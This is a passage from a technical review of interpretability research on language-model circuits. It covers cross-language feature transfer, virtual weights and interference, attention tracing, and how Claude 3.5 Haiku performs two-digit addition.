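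The comparison between the models is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of size, because each model has its own transcoder and the transcoders can split features to different degrees. The measure also counts a feature as shared if it is active at all, so it does not show that the model uses the feature in the same way in both languages.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, controlled the training data directly. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each transcoder feature, they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

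H = −Σₗ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of the text sequences that activate the feature which are in language l. They rescaled H to run from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all five. A feature split evenly between two languages scores 0.43.

In every mixture, the score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore do not depend on English being dominant, or even present, in the training data. A 4-layer model lacked the pattern. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size, although they also trained that model on simpler text.

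Another of their figures is hard to interpret. They report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to a non-English language overlap with those specific to English. But they call a feature specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if those sequences were split exactly evenly between them, so the reported overlap does not fit the definition.

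Sharing also varies with the task. In the same models, the circuits for predicting function words, such as the word after "It was a piece", were largely language-specific. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families, and found circuits that were partly shared but neither uniform nor fully independent of language. Sharing depended less on the language than on whether the sentence required the same visible grammatical change. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found one neuron for plural nouns in several languages and another that separated English singular pronouns from Russian nouns and pronouns. A result about antonyms therefore doesn't guarantee that a model shares its grammar circuits to the same degree.

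### Replications in other models

Several later studies reproduced parts of these results, but only some of them moved features between prompts:

| Study | Model | Experiment | Tests transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Graphs for a Dallas prompt and the French antonym prompt | No |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 | Graph for the opposite of "large" | No |
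| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Rescaling a prompt's own neurons | No |
| *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* | Gemma-2-2B | Rescaling a prompt's own intermediate step | No |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma-2-2B-it | Swapping states, authors, founders and painters | Yes |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Small multilingual models | Swapping languages, adding a missing group | Partly |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Gemma-3-4B-it | Swapping planets between images | Yes, in one example |

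Rescaling shows that a group matters on its own prompt. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, doubling the features for the unnamed state or country raised the probability of the right capital, and setting them to zero lowered it. This held for prompts the model had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong. The result is evidence of an intermediate step on many prompts, but it doesn't show that the step from one prompt would work in another prompt's circuit.

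Harrasse and colleagues came closer to a full transfer when they changed the output language. They set the late-layer features for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top answer usually required changing more features or trying other intervention strengths. They intervened near the output, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed the language in the first few layers, which is a harder test because more of the circuit has to respond correctly.

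In another experiment, the researchers tried to repair a failure. The model trained on 90% English could not complete the Arabic version of "The opposite of 'men' is". Its graph lacked a "Men&Women" group that was present in most of the other languages. When the researchers added this group and suppressed the features for copying "men", the model gave the right answer.

This was only partly a transfer, because the researchers did not use activations from a donor prompt. They added the group's decoder vectors together and multiplied the sum by a factor, trying values from 1 to 30 to find the best one. The experiment shows that the later layers can turn the added signal into the right Arabic word. It is weaker evidence that the missing group caused the failure, since a strong signal for "women" might correct the answer whatever the cause.

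*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extended the test to images, using pictures of Mars and Earth, each with the text "This is the planet". On the Mars picture, the researchers suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated the Earth features they had found with the Earth picture. The later features and the output changed to concepts related to Earth.

They ran all their interventions in the replacement model, which has transcoders in place of the original model's MLP layers. The feature swap therefore shows that the replacement model can use the Earth features in this way, but it does not test whether the original model can.

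### When a swap forces the answer

A successful swap might push the model to the predicted answer by a route that it does not normally use. Suppose a "California" feature has a weak direct connection that adds 0.3 to the logit for "Sacramento" per unit of activation, and "Sacramento" needs another 3 points to become the top answer (invented numbers). At a natural activation of 2, the direct connection adds only 0.6, so the model has to rely on the route through "say a capital". At six times that activation, the direct connection adds 3.6, so the swap would succeed even if the route through "say a capital" played no part.

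This objection is serious for any swap that works only at high strength. But needing high strength does not prove that the swap worked through an abnormal mechanism, because some information about Texas can remain after a researcher suppresses the "Texas" group, and the new features have to overcome it. Researchers can test for this by replacing the whole MLP output at that token with the donor's, at natural strength and over the same layers. If this changes the answer and the features alone do not, the group is probably incomplete.

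Other controls address the objection from different sides:

- **Unrelated groups of equal size.** Adding unrelated features with the same total vector length should not produce the predicted answer. Birardi and Paulo's random and shuffled groups did far worse than the labelled ones, although matching the number of features does not guarantee an equally large push.
- **The wrong position.** A group that plays its normal role should work best where the original group was active. The "green" feature passed this test.
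- **A different question.** The same features should lead to different answers when the recipient prompt asks for something else. The synonym and heat features did so across languages.
- **The reverse swap.** If the two groups are interchangeable, moving "Texas" into the Oakland prompt should produce "Austin" at a similar strength.

The most direct control is to block the expected route during the swap. A researcher could activate "California" on the Dallas prompt while holding "say a capital" at zero. If the swap works through that group, "Sacramento" should lose most of its advantage, and the model might name the state instead. If "Sacramento" remains the top answer, the moved features are reaching it by another route. Repeating the test at several injection strengths would show whether that other route dominates only when the injection is unnaturally large.

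## Global weights and the problem of interference

Each transfer experiment covers one donor prompt and one recipient, but a transcoder's weights are the same on every prompt. If the weights connect two features, they do so on all prompts, including those that no one has traced. A global weight is any measure of the connection between two features that is meant to apply across prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the global inputs to the model's "harmful requests" features included features for many specific categories of harm. The graph of a single request about poisons could not have shown this, because features for fraud or hacking would probably be inactive on that request.

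Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand. Many large weights have no effect in practice, and the simplest kind of global weight leaves out attention. Global weights describe the replacement model, so they are evidence about the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it.

### Three routes between features

On a given prompt, a source feature can influence a target feature by three routes:

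- **Residual-direct:** the source writes to the residual stream at its token, and the target reads from the stream at the same token in a later layer.
- **Attention-direct:** one or more attention heads carry what the source wrote, usually to a later token, and the target reads it there.
- **Indirect:** the source excites or inhibits other transcoder features, which then affect the target.

An edge in an attribution graph combines the first two routes, while indirect effects appear as paths of several edges.

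The residual-direct effect is the source's activation multiplied by the virtual weight, which is the same for every prompt, apart from normalization. The attention-direct effect also depends on the attention patterns.

### Deriving the virtual weight

Let aₛ be the activation of a CLT feature s in layer ℓₛ, and d(ℓ) its decoder vector for layer ℓ. A target t in layer ℓₜ reads the residual stream before the MLP of its own layer has written anything. By then, the source has added

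aₛ · [d(ℓₛ) + d(ℓₛ + 1) + … + d(ℓₜ − 1)]

The target's pre-activation is the inner product of the residual stream with its encoder vector eₜ. The source's share of it is therefore aₛ · V, where

V = ⟨ d(ℓₛ) + … + d(ℓₜ − 1), eₜ ⟩

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and a layer-3 source has the decoders (0.4, 0.1), (0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.2) for layers 3 to 5. These add up to (0.8, 0.2). For a target in layer 6 with the encoder (0.5, 0.5), the virtual weight is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.5. For a target in layer 4 with the same encoder, only the first decoder contributes, so the virtual weight is 0.25.

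The approach goes back to two papers from 2024 that introduced transcoders. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that transcoders and the outputs of attention heads form an exactly linear graph for a given input, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to find a circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to describe connections for the model as a whole, a property they called input-invariance. Their transcoders had one decoder per feature, so the virtual weight was the inner product of the source's decoder and the target's encoder. In their example about Polish surnames, a researcher could look up the weight from an English-surname feature to the same target without running any text through the model.

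### Why unwanted connections arise

A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Almost every source therefore has a non-zero virtual weight to almost every later target, whether or not the connection is useful.

For example, suppose that five sources in a model must each drive a different target through only two dimensions. The model can space the five directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. Each source then has a weight of 1 to its own target, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to two of the others, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the remaining two. If each target has a threshold of 0.4 and only one source is active at a time, only the right target switches on. The 20 weights between mismatched sources and targets have no effect on the result, although half of them are almost as large in magnitude as the five useful ones.

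Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They use "interference weight" to mean a potentially large virtual weight between features that are never active together on real text. The weight never affects the model's behaviour on such text, but someone reading the weights would mistake it for part of a circuit.

### Evidence from the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues first illustrated the problem with a feature in their 18-layer research model that promotes the names of games. They listed its largest positive and negative virtual weights. A few made sense, such as those to another "say a game name" feature and to one for ultimate frisbee. Many of the others were to features with no clear relation to games.

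They then sampled 1,000 features, with equal numbers from each layer, and calculated all their incoming and outgoing virtual weights. Using about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data, they checked which connected pairs were ever active together. Most weights were small, and most of the smallest weights connected features that were never active together. Surprisingly, so did a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, or roughly the top one in a million.

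They call this suggestive of interference but not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which the connections matter. If a pair never occurs in 150 million independent tokens, its true rate could still be as high as one in 50 million at 95% confidence, or 20,000 occurrences in a trillion tokens. The 1,000 features also came from pruned graphs of addition prompts, so they may not represent the whole dictionary.

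For negative weights, the absence of joint activity is even weaker evidence, because a strong inhibitory connection may be the reason the two features are never active together.

### Weighting connections by their use

One way to reduce interference is to study only the features active on a narrow task, as Ameisen and colleagues did for addition. Another is to combine the virtual weights with statistics about which features are active together. With i as the source and j as the target, the expected residual attribution is

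ERA = V · E[aᵢ · 1(aⱼ > 0)]

Here E is an average over all tokens in a dataset, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average residual-direct contribution of the source to the target, counting only the tokens where the target is active. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same measure earlier.

Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues also defined a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

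TWERA = V · E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. Dividing by E[aⱼ] also keeps the score from being low just because the target is rarely active. Suppose the target is active on one token in a thousand, with an activation of 2, the source has an activation of 3 on those tokens, and V is 0.5. ERA is 0.5 · 0.003 = 0.0015, whereas TWERA is 0.5 · 0.006 / 0.002 = 1.5. The TWERA score is the amount the source contributes whenever the target is active.

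When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable. The ranking kept the other "say a game name" feature and the ultimate frisbee feature and removed many unrelated ones. They judged this by looking at one example in the main text. The example shows that the virtual weights contain useful information, but it doesn't measure how often TWERA finds the right connections.

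### Four example pairs

The following invented pairs show what the score rewards. In each case, the target's average activation E[aⱼ] is 0.01.

| Pair | V | E[aᵢ aⱼ] | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight, never used | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate weight, often used | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Tiny weight, strong co-activation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Strong inhibitory weight | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

As intended, the score ranks the moderate weight above the large unused one, whereas ranking by size alone would reverse the order.

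The tiny weight gets the highest score because its source has an average activation of 12 when the target is active. The score correctly reflects the source's average contribution to the target, which is 0.05 · 12 = 0.6. But the two features may just respond to the same texts, and a weight of 0.05 could easily be a by-product of crowded directions. TWERA removes interference between features that are never active together, but it can amplify interference between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with strong TWERA values, and they conclude that the measure does much more than remove large interference weights.

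The inhibitory weight gets a score of 0 because the target is switched off whenever the source is active, so the product of their activations is always 0. If the inhibition sometimes failed, the score would be negative, and more reliable suppression would bring it closer to 0. TWERA therefore gives the same score to a connection that never matters and to one that may determine the model's answer.

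### Finding inhibitory connections

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit of this kind. Features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features, which lets the model answer questions about people it knows. Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers found the circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown name, "Michael Batkin". The "can't answer" features are active on only one prompt of each pair, so researchers can identify them as features that might have been active on the other. This comparison works when a researcher already suspects which contrast matters. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest removing features one at a time to see which inactive features become active.

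A global measure could take inhibition into account by calculating what would happen without the connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), does this for a small transformer. It compares the target's activation f with the activation it would have if the source's contribution were missing:

Δf = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − aᵢ V)

Here f_pre is the target's pre-activation, and JumpReLU passes values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to 0. Suppose the inhibitory source in the table has an activation of 2 and so contributes −6, while the target's other inputs add up to 4. The pre-activation is −2, so the target is off. Without the source, the pre-activation would be 4, which is above a threshold of 1. The effect is Δf = 0 − 4 = −4, although TWERA is 0. The drawback is the compute required, because this calculation passes through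 the nonlinearity on each token and cannot use one average for all weights.

### Dependence on the dataset

TWERA measures both how strong a connection is and how much it is used in a dataset. Suppose a target is active in both code and prose, but the source is active only in code, where its activation is 5 whenever the target is active. If code accounts for 20% of the target's total activation in one dataset and 80% in another, the source's weighted average is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. With V = 0.5, TWERA rises from 0.5 to 2.0 between the two datasets, although no weight in the model has changed.

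Golimblevskaia and colleagues raise this objection to TWERA, and it also limits the advantage of weights over graphs. Ameisen and colleagues note that ERA is similar to averaging the attribution graphs of many tokens while keeping only the connections within a single token position. Such an average can merge two mechanisms that never operate on the same prompt.

TWERA also gives a low score to a source that matters only rarely. If a source accounts for 1% of the target's activation but is indispensable in those cases, it will rank below sources that contribute a little every time. For a "harmful requests" feature, such a source could be a rare category of harm. TWERA mainly identifies the inputs that usually activate a feature, so a researcher who wants to know which inputs can activate it needs the virtual weights and a test of each candidate.

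Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a method called WeightLens that replaces the dataset with such a test. It looks for the input tokens that activate a feature in three steps:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder by the embedding of every token and keeps only outliers, which are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model.
2. It finds outlying virtual weights from features in earlier layers, with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens that describe those features to the list.
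3. It runs each candidate token through the model and keeps the tokens that activate the feature.

The last step is necessary because even if the virtual weights from a layer of 16,384 features were normally distributed noise, about 22 would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also found that outlying connections do not always hold across contexts.

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Compared with descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations, its descriptions were about as good or better at predicting texts that activate the feature, but worse at covering everything that activates it. Weights alone can therefore explain many features that respond to particular tokens. In the two newer models, most features depend on context, so a method that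 tests tokens in isolation cannot describe them.

### Interference in networks with known answers

In a large model, nobody knows which weights are interference, so a filter such as TWERA is hard to evaluate. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks whose intended connections they knew. One network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover each one, so the ideal weights connect every feature only to itself. The researchers classified a weight as real if removing it increased the network's loss by more than a small amount.

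The real weights matched across two such networks with different random seeds, but the interference weights were unrelated. The same comparison might help identify real weights in larger models, though matching features between two separately trained models would be difficult. In a more complex network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

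Olah and colleagues also compared several filters that need little compute, including the target-weighted score. They argue for judging a filter by how much of the network's performance its selected weights account for, because missing a minor weight does little harm. The filters looked much more promising by this measure than by the share of real weights they found. Olah and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

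They also question whether researchers can ignore interference. Interference weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Two features that are never active together on ordinary text might be active together on such an input. A circuit that leaves out interference weights may therefore describe the model's normal behaviour correctly but fail to predict its behaviour under attack.

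### A one-layer language model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a trained language model small enough that they could measure the effects of individual weights. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced the MLP layer with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out the connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those through attention. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for each original parameter, so training could not have adjusted them all independently.

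Each weight was measured for effectiveness, an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, and helpfulness, the average increase in loss when it is removed. The definition of interference used with these measures is broader and covers both irrelevant and harmful weights.

The clearest example is the direct connection from the token "IN" to the possible next tokens. Its largest weight promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. This example is stronger evidence than the unused weights in the 18-layer model, because the researchers checked the entire training set and measured the effect on the loss. The weight also cannot be a transcoder error, because the connection runs from token to output without passing through any feature.

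Only some large weights were misleading. The strongest output weights of a feature for Chinese text promoted parts of Chinese characters and were very helpful. But the strongest output weights of a feature for the ends of French and other European words connected it to Arabic-script tokens. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

Removing the least effective 70% of weights increased the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. In a random sample, however, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, although many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million connections, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model.

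Interference is only part of the difficulty, because even a perfect filter would leave too many connections to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units, and they expect more progress from finding better units than from improving the score. For example, the model's weights might be simpler if they connected parts of speech instead of individual words.

They also report that effectiveness gives results quite similar to those of earlier measures of expected attribution. But they made this comparison with a modified form of ERA that includes the counterfactual calculation for weights into features, so it is not evidence that TWERA in its original form handles inhibition. The percentages also may not apply to larger models, because the model was tiny and its loss was still falling when training ended.

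### When attention carries the information

Virtual weights and TWERA describe only what happens at a single token, so they do not capture the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" in the Dallas graph, which runs through attention. If the two features are never active on the same token, their TWERA is 0, even though the edge is central to the explanation.

Each head has its own fixed connection between two features. For a single head h, the contribution is

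aₛ · αₕ · ⟨Oₕ dₛ, eₜ⟩

where αₕ is the attention from the target's token to the source's token, Oₕ is the matrix that the head applies to the information it moves, and dₛ is the sum of what the source wrote before the head's layer. A list of the inner products, which are the same on every prompt, would show what each head could carry, but not when it does so.

Chains of heads multiply the number of connections. At each attention layer between the two features, the information can pass through any one head or stay in the residual stream. With 8 heads per layer and 5 layers, this gives 9⁵ = 59,049 routes, only one of which is residual-direct.

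Leaving out attention can also make the residual-direct weights misleading. One feature in the model of Turner and colleagues is active mainly on newlines in computer code, and its main input is attention to earlier pieces of code. Other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but strong negative direct weights keep the feature from activating on them. The feature's largest positive direct inputs come from position in the text, so the direct weights alone suggest that it detects where a token is. However, attention carries a signal about position that nearly cancels those inputs.

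### Adding attention to the circuits

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain why a head attends to a particular token. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions: the query, where the head is collecting information, and the key, where it might collect it from. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features,

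score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ · ⟨vᵢ, W vⱼ⟩ + bias and error terms

where i runs over the query's features, j runs over the key's features, v is a feature's vector and W is a fixed matrix for the head. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in a graph.

This supplied a step that Lindsey and colleagues could only infer. On the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", a limited set of heads carried the connection from "small" to "large". When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side of these heads, the model began to predict French synonyms of "small".

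The method still explains one prompt at a time, and it loses part of what made transcoders suitable for global analysis. Kamath and colleagues traced from layer to layer with sparse autoencoders to avoid chains of heads, so attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt being studied.

Multitoken transcoders, which Anthropic described in a 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, would keep more of the structure fixed because each feature has its own constant combination of attention heads that carries it between tokens. Kamath and colleagues tried this approach too, but its errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University also replaces the attention layers with interpretable units. Users can now build graphs with these units for Qwen3-1.7B, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit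 Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, but each graph still describes one prompt.

Other work studies attention directly from the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates how strongly every pair of features would attract a head's attention, then looks for features that attend to only a few others or attract attention from many. With 16,000 features, there are 256 million pairs for each head. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns such interactions into rules, such as "if one feature is followed later by another, a certain output feature becomes more likely." Neither method's descriptions depend on a single prompt, but interference can also produce large pairwise weights.

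The most promising evidence of a general attention mechanism combines results from individual prompts with an analysis of the weights. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attended when the colour fitted the object and another that attended when it did not. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In the weights, the interactions between features were mostly positive for the heads that detect a match and mostly negative for those that detect a mismatch. This pattern agrees with both examples and does not depend on either prompt. However, it describes only each head's overall tendency, and Kamath and colleagues have not established which other kinds of facts these heads can check.

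## Two-digit addition as a circuit that holds across prompts

Ameisen and colleagues chose a narrow task for their study of virtual weights: adding two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could run every one and combine the results with supernodes, virtual weights and interventions. Addition is the only case study in their paper with all four kinds of evidence.

Both models received each sum in the form "calc: 36+59=". Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 10,000 correctly, and the 18-layer research model answered 98.6% correctly. The prompts include the prefix "calc:" because the smaller model does much better with it. The two models have similar families of addition features, but the 18-layer model's features are less precise. Most of the detailed results concern Claude 3.5 Haiku.

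### The graph for 36 + 59

The graph for this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains three main kinds of feature. In their labels, "_" stands for any digit and "~" for "approximately".

| Kind | Example | Active when |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "add _9" | one of the numbers ends in 9 |
| Lookup table | "_6 + _9" | one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum | "sum = _5" | the sum ends in 5 |

These features form parallel paths. On the path for the final digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 excite the "_6 + _9" feature, which excites "sum = _5". On the path for the magnitude, a feature for adding a number near 57 excites a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which excites "sum ~92". Another path works at moderate precision. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output. The magnitude estimate is rough, but it is close enough to pick out 95, the nearest number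 to 92 that ends in 5.

A person who adds on paper starts with the units and carries a 1 to the tens. The graph has no such step, and none is needed because the estimate of the sum covers tens and units together. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, which is not how it computed the sum. They also traced the answer to "What is 36+59?" in a chat and found the same set of features as in the short prompt, so the circuit did not depend on the "calc:" format.

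### Operand plots

Ameisen and colleagues drew an operand plot for each feature to find out what it responds to. The plot is a 100 by 100 grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Each cell shows how active the feature is at the "=" token for that pair of numbers. They took the idea from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which plotted neurons this way.

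The pattern in a feature's plot shows what the feature depends on. If a feature depends on only one of the numbers, its plot has horizontal or vertical stripes. If it depends on the sum, the plot has diagonal lines, because all cells with the same sum lie on a diagonal. If it depends on the final digits of both numbers, the plot is a regular grid of points.

When the researchers had only text examples, they at first mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature. This was an easy mistake because a number ending in 5 tends to come next in the text in either case. An ideal "sum = _5" feature is active on 1,000 of the 10,000 sums, and an ideal "_6 + _9" feature is active on only 200 of those 1,000. The plots show the difference, because 17 + 28 activates the "sum = _5" feature but not the "_6 + _9" feature.

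Text examples also made it hard to tell low-precision features of different scales apart. They didn't always show whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the dataset.

An operand plot avoids these problems by recording the feature's activation at the "=" token for every possible pair of operands in prompts of this form. It therefore completely describes the feature as a function of the two numbers on these prompts. It doesn't show what the feature does in other contexts, such as a table or a bibliography, and a person still has to decide what to call the pattern.

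### Why a lookup step is necessary

It would be simpler for a "sum = 5" feature to read the two numbers directly. Ameisen and colleagues show why this is impossible for a feature that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. If the first number contributes p(a), the second contributes q(b), and c is a constant, the feature's pre-activation is

h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c

It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

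because both sides equal p(1) + p(2) + q(3) + q(4) + 2c. A "sum = 5" feature has to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Suppose that both pre-activations are 3 and the threshold is 1 (invented numbers). The left side is then 6, so at least one term on the right is 3 or more. The feature will also be active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. The four sums are the corners of a parallelogram in the operand plot, and Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

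Lookup features solve the problem in two steps. One feature can respond only to 1 + 4, for example if each number contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5. A second feature can respond only to 2 + 3 in the same way. A later "sum = 5" feature can then simply add the two lookup features, neither of which is active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

The argument relies on attention and normalization working the same way for all four sums. If the model attended to the numbers differently depending on their values, the contributions would no longer simply add up.

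### The weights between addition features

Five pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8). The graph for 36 + 59 can show only 6 and 9, but the virtual weights connect the features for all five pairs.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examined the virtual weights among them. This removes most of the interference, because most of it involves features unrelated to addition. For example, a sum feature may have a large weight from a board-game feature, but the filter excludes the board-game feature. For the remaining pairs, a researcher can overlay the two operand plots to see exactly which sums activate both features at the "=" token, whereas in ordinary text this overlap has to be estimated from a sample.

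Most of the remaining connections made sense in terms of the operand plots. Add features connect to lookup features, lookup features to sum features, and sum features to more precise sum features and the output. Features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and similar features. This is the general version of the path in the single graph. Lookup features also act on the output directly, so "_6 + _9" slightly raises all numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

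The cut-off excludes features that are active on too few prompts. A feature for one memorised sum, such as 36 + 59, would be active on at most two prompts, counting both orders, and a feature for sums of exactly 5 would be active on only six. The weight graph therefore can't show whether the model has also memorised individual sums.

Ameisen and colleagues published an interactive graph of the virtual weights between 2,931 features of the 18-layer model. It is evidence that this smaller model has the same kind of structure as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but readers can't use it to check a particular connection in Haiku.

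Virtual weights are more useful for studying addition than most other tasks. Attention has to move the two numbers to the "=" token, but much of the remaining computation happens at that token, where virtual weights apply.

### Suppressing parts of the circuit

To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues set one supernode at a time to the negative of its normal activation on 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the whole final-digit path, including "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and the features for sums ending in 95. The magnitude path, including "sum ~92", stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the low-precision features for either number weakened the magnitude path but not the final-digit path.

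The answers changed in a similar way. With the final 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, and with the final 9 suppressed, it answered 91. Both results support the separation of the two paths, since the tens digit remained 9, as the intact magnitude path predicts. Neither is good evidence for a theory of how the model picks a last digit once the path for it is damaged. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would predict 92 rather than 91 in the second case, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

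Suppressing features later in the circuit made the answer less precise. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5. Suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider band, perhaps the one that "sum ~92" promotes.

These interventions were all done on one sum. The claim that the circuit works the same way on the other 9,999 is based on the operand plots and the weights, which show that the parts are active where they should be and have suitable connections. Repeating the suppression on a random sample of sums would test the claim directly. It would also show how often the last digit follows the pattern of the 98 and how often it follows the pattern of the 91.

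### The same lookup feature outside explicit sums

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature was also active in many texts that contain no plus sign. When they examined these texts, they often found a reason to expect a number ending in 5:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One began at minute 6 of the hour, so it should end at about minute 45.
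- In a table of costs, each entry was about $9,000 more than the one before. The last complete entry was $26,880, so the next should begin with 35.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next item was the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The citation is the most surprising case, because 1959 appears nowhere in the text. In its graph, five features that were also active on the plain sums combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

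A feature can be active in a text without affecting the prediction, so the researchers intervened on the model's features as it processed the citation. Suppressing the lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it weakened the sum and output features enough to change the predicted year. In a small version of the transfer test, they then replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with the "_9 + _9" feature. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

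This swap is better evidence than the 98 in the plain sum, because the lookup table predicts the new digit in advance. But it covers only one citation. For the astronomical and cost tables, the evidence is only that the feature is active at the right place. How the model recognises that a text calls for addition and finds the numbers to add remains unexplained in all three cases.

Lookup features can also supply an intermediate result. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the "4 + 5" features promote the answer 9, as they would in a plain sum. Together with features that indicate the type of expression, they also drive a path that uses the 9 in the multiplication to reach 27. Labelling their supernode "say 9" would be accurate for a plain sum but would leave out their role in the multiplication here.

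### Heuristics, clocks and a shared module

Three other groups studied addition in open models with different tools, and their descriptions sound quite different.

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual MLP neurons in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, across all four basic arithmetic operations. About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an even first number. They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types, which they had defined by looking at the plots. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern slightly more likely, and only the correct answer fits most of the patterns.

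To test this, they removed all neurons of one type and compared accuracy on sums that match the pattern with accuracy on sums that do not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29% on matching sums, from about 95%, and by less on the other sums. When the model got a sum wrong, it had suitable heuristics, but the neurons together gave the right answer too little support.

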